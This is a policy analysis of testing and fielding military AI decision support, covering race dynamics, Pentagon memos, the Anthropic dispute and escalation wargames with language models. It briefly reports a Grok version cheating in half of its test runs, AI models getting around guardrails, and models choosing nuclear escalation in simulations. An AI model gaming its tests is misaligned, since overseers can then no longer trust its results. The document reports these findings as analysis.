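Shadow use exposes the system to the snow, decoys and missing data that a test range doesn't reproduce, but it is slow. A system that makes 200 recommendations a day takes 15 days to reach 3,000. If evaluators can establish the truth in only one case in five, collecting 3,000 usable cases takes 75 days, and a military that changes models every month would have replaced this one twice by then. Evaluators can't treat the staff's decision as the right answer, because the staff make mistakes too. Shadow use also doesn't show how officers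 would react to the advice, and their reaction was the weak point on the Vincennes.

The next stage gives the software a limited role in which its errors do little harm or are easy to catch. It might forecast ammunition needs first, then suggest which battery should fire on targets that people have already identified, and only later flag new targets in open country. Targets near villages would come last, if at all. When the region or season changes, the software should return to shadow use for the affected tasks, since the earlier evidence comes from different conditions.

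At every stage, the platform should log the model version, the age of its data, every option it offered, the officer's own checks and the outcome. Without the version number, investigators can't tell whether a run of errors began with a new model.

Commanders also need to decide in advance when to withdraw a system, because during a campaign there will always be reasons to keep it. Suppose the standard is one serious error in 1,000 recommendations, and the rule is to go back to the previous model after four confirmed errors in any batch of 1,000. A system that just meets the standard would trigger the rule in about 2 percent of batches. A system with five times that error rate would trigger it in 73 percent. For the gravest errors, such as recommending a strike on a hospital, a single case should be enough to withdraw the system. The rule works only if the previous model is still available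 and the staff can still do the job without either model.

### Faults that appear only in real use

Supporters of faster fielding reasonably reply that some faults never show up in tests. Crowe called the Vincennes incident one of the Navy's first experiences of Aegis in battle. Maven Smart System got better because the XVIII Airborne Corps kept using it after a poor first test. Waiting also has a drawback if the old process is slower and produces more mistakes.

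Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco therefore recommend introducing such tools step by step in command centres, during exercises and real operations, and passing what users find back to the engineers. They also want the Pentagon to send data and evaluation teams to the combatant commands. This recommendation is easy to overlook when people cite the corps as proof that soldiers and programmers can solve problems by themselves. Kane and Chaudhry likewise consider it obsolete to test a model once and then use it indefinitely, because generative models change so often.

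This is a strong argument for continuing to test after fielding, but it doesn't justify skipping the tests beforehand. Thousands of trials on recorded data can find common faults without endangering anyone, so soldiers and civilians encounter fewer of them. Real use also reveals faults only when somebody checks the results. Officers may never learn that the software missed a launcher, and even after the Minab school strike the Pentagon skipped the last stage of its usual damage assessment.

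## How competition shortens testing

A military that spends three months testing a new model risks a rival using a similar one in the meantime. If both sides worry about this, both may cut their tests short, even though each would be better off if neither did. The US government has openly adopted this reasoning in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which calls military AI a race and lists testing among the obstacles to winning it. There is much less evidence about what America's rivals have fielded, so it is hard to tell how close the race is.

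### Who is competing

| | In use | Planned or wanted | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Maven in every combatant command and in the war with Iran | The Agent Network; access for more units | Budgets, contracts and user counts, but few error rates |
| Ukraine | Delta, at the front every day | More automatic detection in its video | The defence ministry's own figures |
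| Israel | Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza | Little is public | Officers' anonymous accounts and the army's denials |
| NATO | Its own version of Maven, since June 2026 | Use by more members, such as Poland | Announcements without performance data |
| Britain | Palantir software; trials of a targeting network | A "digital targeting web" by 2027 | Government plans and contracts |
| China | Experiments; the extent of real use is unknown | Decision support for most military tasks | Procurement requests and military writings |
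| Russia | Older automated command systems | A battlefield awareness system called Svod | Official statements and scattered battlefield reports |

The US, Ukraine and Israel have all used decision support heavily in war. Ukraine's system, Delta, has the most unusual history because it grew out of the work of a volunteer group, Aerorozvidka, rather than a large defence contract.

NATO and Britain are customers more than competitors. Britain signed a partnership with Palantir in September 2025 to speed up military planning and targeting. Britain's defence review that year promised a digital targeting web, which would link sensors to weapons across all its services. The British Army has tried out an early version, Asgard, on exercise in Estonia.

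China matters most to American planners and is the hardest case to judge. Chinese military writers expect AI to speed up sensing and command enough to change the character of war. They call the result "intelligentised" warfare. China's 2019 defence white paper described this kind of war as approaching. The Pentagon's annual reports on China describe a related concept, multi-domain precision warfare, in which software would find the weak points in an opponent's network of forces so that Chinese units could strike them together. These sources describe what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) would like to do.

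Procurement requests are more concrete. In February 2026 CSET published a study of thousands of PLA requests for AI to merge sensor data, support commanders' decisions and find targets. But a request for a strike-planning tool mainly shows that some unit lacked a satisfactory one. The requests don't show which products arrived, whether they worked or whether anyone used them. They could also understate China's progress, because the PLA wouldn't advertise its most secret projects. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so nobody, including the PLA, has seen its software perform in one.

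Even less public evidence is available on Russia. The country has had a national command centre in Moscow since 2014 and has been developing Svod, a system meant to give front-line units a shared picture of the battlefield, but there is little independent information about how well either supports decisions.

Nobody can rank these countries with much confidence, because they fight different enemies and publish different measures. Ukraine's 70 percent detection rate and Maven's 60 percent identification rate, for example, don't count the same errors. The US probably leads in the number of people using such software and in connecting it to a global force, and Ukraine probably leads in recent battlefield data. Saying whether China is level with the US, six months behind it or six years behind it would be a guess.

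A Chinese analyst who studied the US would have a similar problem. The analyst would find a strategy that declares a race, a large budget request for Maven and a press release about the Agent Network, but no error rates for either program. The analyst might naturally assume that the software works. Each side can end up racing to match capabilities that the other has announced but not shown to work.

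### A two-sided game

A simple game shows why both sides might field early even if both know the software is unreliable. Two militaries each choose between testing a new system fully and fielding it early. If both test, neither gains an advantage, and each scores 0. If only one fields early, it gains 4 points from its advantage and the other loses 4. Any side that fields early also loses *f* points, the expected loss from using an unreliable system. For example, if a failure would lose it 10 points and has a 10 percent chance of happening, *f* is 1.

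| | Rival tests | Rival fields early |
|---|---|---|
| **We test** | 0 for us, 0 for the rival | −4 for us, 4 − f for the rival |
| **We field early** | 4 − f for us, −4 for the rival | −f for us, −f for the rival |

Suppose *f* is 1. If the rival tests, we get 3 by fielding early and 0 by testing. If the rival fields early, we lose 1 by doing the same and 4 by testing. Fielding early is therefore better for us whatever the rival does, and the rival can make the same calculation. Both field early and lose 1, although both would have scored 0 by testing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

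The same holds for any *f* between 0 and 4. Once *f* is above 4, a military does better to test whatever its rival does, because the harm from faults outweighs the advantage of fielding first.

The threshold depends on what officials believe about the cost. Suppose the true cost, *f*, is 6, but both sides estimate it at 2. Both then field early and lose 6 each, which is worse than falling behind. Testing is the main way to find out what *f* is, so a military that cuts its testers also becomes less able to notice that it has cut too much.

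It also matters who is harmed. Many victims of a wrong strike are foreign civilians, who have no say in when the system is ready. If a military counts only half the harm its errors do, it will keep fielding systems early until the actual harm reaches 8.

The 4 points for being first are as uncertain as the cost. If an early lead soon disappears, as it often has with technology that rivals can copy, it might be worth only 1 point. The threshold then falls to 1, and with *f* at 2 both sides would choose to test even if neither trusted the other. Officials who exaggerate the value of being first therefore shorten testing even if they judge the faults accurately.

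The game is a poor model of real decision support in several ways. Militaries face this choice repeatedly, because suppliers keep releasing new models. With *f* at 1, a side that fields early alone gains 3 points. If its rival responds by fielding early in every later round, both lose 1 point per round, and the first side's gain is gone after three of those rounds. Two patient rivals could therefore keep testing out of self-interest. But each would have to see whether the other had tested, which is difficult because neither publishes its test plans and an outside observer can't tell a platform that went through 3,000 trials from one that went through 30.

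A headquarters can also test new software while fielding it, by running it in shadow use or giving it only low-risk tasks. And the game treats both sides as alike, but Ukraine's situation is quite different from that of the US in peacetime. Ukraine was invaded and loses soldiers every day that a useful tool stays in the laboratory, so it has a strong reason to field early even if Russia's software is terrible.

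### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known formal model of cutting corners in an AI race. In the model, several teams race to build the first extremely powerful AI, not military software. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

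The model adds *enmity*, which measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team is just as happy for its rival to win safely as to win itself. At 1, it considers the rival's victory as bad as the disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader would like to be as safe as possible without letting the other team overtake it. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the trailing team can win only by going below *s* minus the leader's head start, so winning is worth about that much to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − enmity). The trailing team holds back as long as the second number is at least as large as the first, and the highest safety level at which it does so is:

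leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level doubles to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. If neither team has a lead, the safety level falls to zero.

Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous in this model. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any of the capabilities, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both capabilities are public, the lead averages one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67 percent. Teams that learn they are nearly level reduce their safety level to almost zero.

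The model adds to the simpler game the idea that how far ahead a military is should affect how much it tests. By this logic, a country with a comfortable lead can be more careful. The Pentagon's January strategy says that the US has a lead and must build on it, but then argues for accepting more risk, which makes sense only if the lead is thin or easy to lose.

The model's assumptions fit decision support less well. In the model, one team wins everything and the race ends, but neither Maven nor a Chinese equivalent would end the competition between militaries. A disaster in the model also destroys the prize for every team, and their shared fear of this restrains them. That fear is mostly absent in decision support, since the strike on the Minab school did not change the competition.

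The result about information is also a poor guide for governments. The teams in the model are uncertain about their rivals' capabilities but not biased about them. Defence planners who lack information tend to assume the worst, partly because no official wants to be the one who missed a threat. If the US overestimates China's progress, better information would probably reduce the pressure to cut testing.

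### The test office and the January 2026 memo

The Pentagon cut its testing staff before it announced the race. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to assess independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. On 28 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and a senior leader) and end its contractor support. If the office still oversees the same number of programmes, each person now covers about twice as many.

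Hegseth justified the cuts by saying that the office duplicated work done elsewhere, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The services run most of their own tests, so testing continues, but with less of a check on testers who work for the same service that wants the product. Competition with China was not the main justification for the cuts, so the race does not fully explain the weaker testing.

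On 9 January 2026, the Department of War made the link to competition explicit in the strategy memo that Hegseth signed. The memo tells staff that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably an AI does what its users intend. In terms of the game, this amounts to claiming that *f* is below 4, though the memo doesn't estimate either number.

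The memo requires suppliers to be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion". It lists test and evaluation, along with contracting and hiring rules, among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate where they inhibit fast fielding. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a law, so it could set aside the Pentagon's own manual on how to test AI.

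The memo's incentives may matter more than the board. The Pentagon's digital and AI office has to rank projects by speed and impact and report every month. It measures how quickly projects deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Later funding depends mainly on use and impact. The memo requires no measure of how often a system is wrong. A project manager who spends an extra month looking for errors will look slower than a colleague who doesn't, and a manager who finds nothing serious will have no number to show for the extra work.

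Seven "pace-setting projects", including the Agent Network, were supposed to prove that this approach works, with first demonstrations to users due within six months, by July. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. Their criticism is a little harsh on some of the projects, since the Pentagon had announced the Agent Network's first uses in June and many staff already had access to GenAI.mil, its platform for general AI models. But an announcement doesn't show that software works, and six months of emphasis on speed produced little public evidence that it does.

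### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject. Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The adoption pillar directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make frontier models available "without delay". The assurance pillar requires all AI the agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing. The memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance even outside the intended conditions.

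Commentators disagree about which pillar of the presidential memorandum on AI matters most. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift towards putting speed of adoption first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the American privacy group EPIC, argues that the memorandum gives civil liberties only nominal support. But Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, considers it more careful than the administration's earlier policy, and attributes the change to reports of AI models getting around their guardrails and to disputes with suppliers.

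Klare is right about the text. The January memo treats testing as a possible blocker, but the June memorandum requires it and outranks the earlier memo. Whether anything changes depends on people and money. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no funding to it. Their objection is slightly unfair, because the memorandum orders the defense secretary, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence to write standard testing methods within 120 days. But it doesn't name anyone to carry out the tests, and it makes a planned AI test range conditional on funding from Congress.

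Kane and Chaudhry also attribute the 30-day rule to the presidential memorandum, but the rule comes from the Pentagon's January memo. The president asked only for "rapid onboarding", so the Pentagon could extend its own deadline without defying the memorandum.

The 120 days ended on 3 October. The testing methods go first to White House officials for review and may contain classified material, so they could exist without the public knowing. They won't change what an officer sees on screen until somebody applies them to a model like the one in Maven.

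Another order, which Trump signed on 2 June, could give testers more time. According to Klare, it lets developers voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review before release. If military testers got access at the same time, they could start work before the 30 days began. But the review is meant to find security flaws, so a model could pass it and still give bad advice about artillery.

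### The case for moving quickly

The Pentagon's best argument is that waiting also leads to deaths and wasted effort. Commercial models improve so quickly that a well-tested old model may make more mistakes than an untested new one. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a US official says a commercial model at home does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, says the leading company changes every month, "maybe every week". According to the January memo, soldiers who have the software can report problems within days.

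Suppose the old model gets 5 percent of its recommendations wrong and the new one probably only 3 percent. A headquarters that handles 200 recommendations a day would avoid about four errors a day by switching. A 60-day test before the switch would have the serious drawback of allowing about 240 errors that the new model would probably have avoided.

But suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the new model has a hidden flaw, such as misreading one coordinate format, that makes it wrong 40 percent of the time. Its expected error rate is then 6.7 percent (0.9 × 3 plus 0.1 × 40), and the old model is the better choice until somebody has checked for the flaw. The check could be short, because a model with the flaw would make about 80 errors on its first day of shadow use. A 30-day deadline leaves enough time to catch flaws of this kind, but not to rule out a rare and deadly error, unless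 the Pentagon hires many more testers or keeps new models away from the most dangerous tasks at first.

Kane and Chaudhry accept much of the Pentagon's case and call the removal of old barriers necessary and long overdue. But they object that the Pentagon authorised seven more suppliers of frontier models without a matching increase in evaluators, legal staff or facilities. They also argue that if nobody has mapped how a model fails, its users will discover the failures themselves, stop trusting it and work around it, and the Pentagon will gain nothing from having deployed it within 30 days.

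The January memo sets the same deadline for AI used in targeting and AI used for office work such as summarising documents. The critics have the stronger case on targeting, where a single mistake can kill many people, but the Pentagon has the stronger case on office work, where the user can usually spot and fix a mistake.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The memo also led to a dispute over who may limit what a model does. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude, Anthropic's model, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The January memo ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract within 180 days.

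Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology from the appeals court's opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in Pentagon systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Maven, the Pentagon's most heavily used targeting platform, was already running on Claude in the campaign against Iran, so the order meant changing its model during the war.

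The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military uses its tools, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. A commander can't rely on software whose maker might object to the mission. NSPM-11 later made this a general rule by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year.

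Anthropic maintains that its two restrictions were reasonable contract terms and that the government punished it for defending them publicly. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from another supplier, but calling the company a security risk also affects its business with other defence contractors.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*), and saw no real basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. Under her order, the Pentagon can still stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

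The appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the other designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported its two-to-one decision on 25 September. The judges held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk under a 2018 law on government supply chains.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the legally required notice and chance to respond. The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. The full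 court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic's restrictions on fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance would not have stopped Claude from ranking targets for an officer to approve. The forced change of model mattered more for decision support. The 180 days ended on 2 September. Eight days later, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the Maven work had moved "months ago".

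He said the move had "been great" and reported that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. Speed and popularity are useful to know about, but they don't show whether the new models recommend the wrong target more or less often, and the Pentagon has published no such comparison. One would be worth having if only because one version of Grok cheated in half of its runs in Gray Swan's tests on office tasks.

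Michael also sensibly concluded from the dispute that the Pentagon should never have depended on a single model. With several suppliers, it can replace one that fails, refuses or falls behind, and it has several models to test. The suppliers also compete with one another. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic, according to Huamani. A company that insists on a restriction, or on more time to test, now knows how quickly a competitor can replace it. Suppliers are therefore in much the same position as the two militaries in the game.

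### Which rules still apply

The law of war applies to every strike, whether or not an officer used Maven to find the target, but American rules on AI have more gaps.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it reach decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Human judgement over the use of force; realistic testing; senior review of some weapons | Only partly, and the boundary is unclear |
| 2026 defence act, section 1061 | The Pentagon must tell Congress about waivers of the directive within 30 days | Only where the directive does |
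| 2026 defence act, section 1533 | A common testing framework and an assessment of every major AI system | Yes |
| NSPM-11 | Reliable, controllable and tested AI in all national security agencies | Yes, but nobody can enforce it in court |

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems," is the best-known of these rules. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that a person has selected. The definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes functions such as pointing out possible targets to an operator and ranking them, which is very close to what Maven does. But those functions have to be part of a weapon system. Maven is a separate platform that sends its results to many weapons, so the Pentagon can reasonably argue that the directive doesn't cover it.

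CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that treating the whole software-run kill chain as a weapon system would require a new definition. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds no agreement even on what counts as an autonomous weapon, and favours updating over starting again. NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. No new version seems to have appeared by early December. The update would be a good opportunity to state whether software that proposes targets needs the same realistic testing as a weapon that attacks them.

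The directive is also only Pentagon policy, so the Barrier Removal Board's power to waive rules that don't come from a law could in principle extend to it. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* requires the defense secretary to explain any waiver of the directive to the defence committees, describe the weapon or technology, and say how long the waiver will last. The section doesn't stop the Pentagon from granting waivers. If Maven falls outside the directive, the section also wouldn't require the Pentagon to report that the board had waived a testing rule for it.

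U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) is less well known but more relevant here. It covers any deployed AI system that has at least 500 users in the department each year, supports military operations, training or planning, and is part of an information system whose failure would do serious damage. Maven has about 200 times the required number of users and almost certainly meets the other conditions.

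The law sets a slow timetable. A team from across the Pentagon must finish the testing framework by 1 June 2027 and the assessments by 1 January 2028, two years after the act passed. If the Pentagon adopts a new model every 30 days, it will have adopted about 24 in that time. The section doesn't require a system to pass an assessment before anyone uses it, and sets no consequence for failing. Congress will get briefings, but the law doesn't require the Pentagon to publish the results.

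The law also puts the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer in charge of the team. The January memo gives the same official's office the job of getting new models to the troops within 30 days and ranking projects by speed. If a system wasn't ready, the official would have to report that despite being responsible for delivering it quickly. Congress could reduce this conflict by having the operational test office do the assessments instead, but that office would first need its staff back.

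The act's other AI provisions mostly build capacity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, section 1534 creates a task force to set up "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where staff can train and try out AI. These could be useful for repeating the same test cases on each new model, provided the scoring doesn't depend on the team that built the tool.

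Congress has been working on stricter rules in the 2027 defence bill. The House proposal on software that influences decisions to use force is aimed at systems like Maven. In the Senate, a provision from Mark Kelly would ensure that people keep authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. In October, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, was still urging strong safeguards in the bill. Kelly's provision would settle who is responsible for a strike, but telling that person how often the software is wrong would also take a testing requirement that applies before fielding and that the Barrier Removal Board can't waive.

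## How fast systems on both sides could affect a crisis

In a crisis between two armed forces that both use decision support, much depends on how each side's software interprets the other's actions, and a testing law binds only the country that passes it. The main danger is inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more severe without either side intending it. This could plausibly happen if software misreads the other side's actions, and human players in simulations have misread each other in the same way without AI. There is much less evidence on whether AI advice makes such escalation more likely, and good warning software could keep some crises from getting worse.

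### How defensive moves can look like an attack

Two hypothetical countries, North and South, are in a dispute over an island. North keeps its missile launchers in one garrison, where South could destroy them all at once.

1. North drives the launchers out and hides them in woods so that they would survive an attack.
2. South's software detects the move. In its training data, launchers usually left their garrison shortly before firing, so it labels the move as preparation for an attack. It recommends putting bombers on alert within the hour.
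3. South's commander approves, because the step seems cautious and easy to reverse.
4. North's software detects crews fuelling the bombers, as they would before a strike on the launchers. It recommends letting the launcher crews fire if they lose contact with headquarters, and North's commander agrees.
5. South's software picks up the radio traffic to the crews and counts it as further evidence of an attack.

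Neither commander wants a war, and a person has approved every step, but neither side has had time to ask the other what it is doing. If a question through an embassy takes an hour to answer and each staff needs a day to react, both sides have time to ask at every step. If each staff reacts in ten minutes, the two sides make six moves before the first answer arrives. The moves also leave less time to respond, because bombers on alert can reach North much sooner than bombers in a hangar.

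South's software erred in the second step because it was trained on peacetime data. Suppose North is planning an attack in 1 out of 100 such disputes, and would move its launchers first in 90 percent of those cases. In peacetime, launchers move for other reasons, such as exercises, only 2 percent of the time. With those rates, the move raises the chance of an attack from 1 percent to 31 percent. But a country that fears an attack will also move its launchers to hide them, perhaps 30 percent of the time. At that rate, the chance of an attack is only 3 percent, so the software overstates the danger about tenfold.

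The fifth step adds a second error. If the software treats three Northern moves as independent evidence, each three times as likely before an attack as otherwise, its estimate of the chance of an attack rises to 21 percent. But if North made the last two moves only because South had put its bombers on alert, they are almost no evidence of what North was planning, and the estimate should stay near 3 percent.

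People also mistake protective moves for deliberate signals. US Department of Defense (2014) describes a simulated conflict in which the Chinese side moved its DF-31 missiles out of their garrison to keep them safe. The American side took this as a deliberate signal of resolve and sent ballistic missile submarines out of port. The Chinese side later moved its own submarines as a signal, but the American side received no intelligence about it. Better surveillance might have revealed the submarine movement, but it would not have prevented the American side from misreading the missile movement.

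James Johnson, a political scientist, has written most directly about how AI could add to such misunderstandings. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) applies Cold War thinking about inadvertent escalation to AI. In another article, he argues that AI decision support will be "fundamentally destabilizing" in strategic decisions because it replaces human critical thinking, empathy, creativity and intuition. That argument is too sweeping, since the players in the Pentagon's simulation had all four and still misread each other.

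### The flash crash and where the comparison fails

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* says several writers expect military AI to create a risk of "flash wars". The usual comparison is with the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon an investment firm used a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index. The program sold faster when trading was heavier, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts, and their programs began selling them back and forth to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This extra trading made the investment firm's program sell faster.

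The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points at its lowest. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then halted trading for five seconds, after which futures prices steadied. Shares regained most of the loss within about half an hour, and exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

The comparison is useful because the programs largely did what their designers intended, and the trouble came from how they interacted. Testing each program alone would probably not have revealed the problem. The Pentagon's task is harder because it can't test its software with China's to see how the two systems respond to each other.

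A military crisis differs from a flash crash in three ways. First, people approve the steps that decision support recommends, although this helps only if they have time to think. Second, forces move slowly. A warship at 30 knots takes about 33 hours to cover 1,000 nautical miles, so both governments would normally have time to notice that something was wrong. The main exceptions are missile defence and cyberattacks, where the action itself can take seconds. These two differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. The third is that a flash war would be harder to recover from, because no institution could pause the fighting as an exchange can pause trading for five seconds, and the sinking of a ship cannot be cancelled like a trade.

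A slower escalation is therefore more realistic. Over several days, both staffs could keep receiving lists of urgent options, approve the ones that look defensive, and then find that their forces are much closer to war.

### Early wargames with machines

RAND, an American research organisation, examined the problem in a wargame published in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The game was set in a future where China dominated its region and the US, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems, and in the game the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, recalls in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had wondered whether robots might fight only each other without anyone caring. But the game produced human casualties, and she says it was different after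 that.

The players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. This is worrying because it gives leaders a reason to reduce human control on purpose. But this was one exploratory game set in an imagined future, and its systems acted by themselves. It showed that the danger was worth studying, but did not measure how large the danger was for systems that only advise.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues replaced the human players with language models. In each simulation, one model played all eight invented nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models from three starting points and ran each combination ten times. They scored each action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

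All five models escalated at the start, and none clearly de-escalated over the two simulated weeks. In some runs, the escalation score rose by more than 50 percent in a single turn. GPT-3.5's score rose the most, from an average of about 10 to 26 in the scenario that began without a conflict. Nuclear attacks made up 0.2 percent of its actions in that scenario, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one.

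The score is a poor measure of how dangerous a model was. GPT-4 averaged 9.8 in the neutral scenario without any violent actions, while Llama 2 averaged 4.4 even though it used violence and occasionally nuclear weapons. GPT-4 scored higher because it took about three times as many actions, and many small provocations can add up to more than a few grave ones.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the neutral scenario to see whether users could control the problem. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model they expected to escalate easily. Making its answers less random cut the average score from 6.4 to 3.3. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score to 2.8 and reduced nuclear attacks from about six across ten runs to none.

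They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results show that careful instructions matter, but they tested only one model, and its score rose over the 14 days even with the best prompt. If fewer than 50 extra words can make a model more restrained, a headquarters that writes "we must win" into its prompt may make it less restrained.

### Language models and human experts

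A model's aggression is hard to judge without knowing what people would have done. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, made the best direct comparison of the two. They put 214 national security experts in 48 teams and gave them a fictional crisis between the US and China near Taiwan in 2026. Each team advised the US president on how to respond to a swarm of Chinese militia boats around an American carrier group. In the second half of the game, an American AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams of experts in the same game.

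Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5's choices differed reliably from the experts' on five, GPT-4's on 11 and GPT-4o's on 12. The newest model was therefore the least like the experts. The models were not consistently more aggressive than people, though. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets, but all the models were more likely to hold fire until someone shot at them.

Two other results are more troubling for anyone who wants to use a model in place of a staff. Describing the simulated experts as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their choices. The simulated discussions also kept up what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", whereas a real staff is valuable partly because some of its members object.

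The comparison with human decision-makers isn't very reassuring either. CSIS's *The Coming Storm* reports that most participants in its crisis games felt a natural pull to escalate once a conflict threatened to become a regional war, even though they didn't expect to gain much by it.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On every turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each announced what it intended to do, which could be a bluff, and chose an action from a list of 30 that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

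At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, even when it was losing badly. The mildest option any model chose was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7 percent of moves.

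The games are especially relevant to inadvertent escalation because they also included accidents. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was a mistake. At least one such accident happened in 86 percent of games. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, once by choice and twice because an accident replaced a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. In one of those two cases, GPT-5.2 described its intended strikes as "strictly limited" to military targets.

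The result also depended on which models played each other. In the same alliance crisis, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals, while a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats of all-out nuclear attack and ended in 16. These were single games, so luck may explain part of the difference. But a military that tested its software only against a copy of the same software could easily miss a dangerous pairing.

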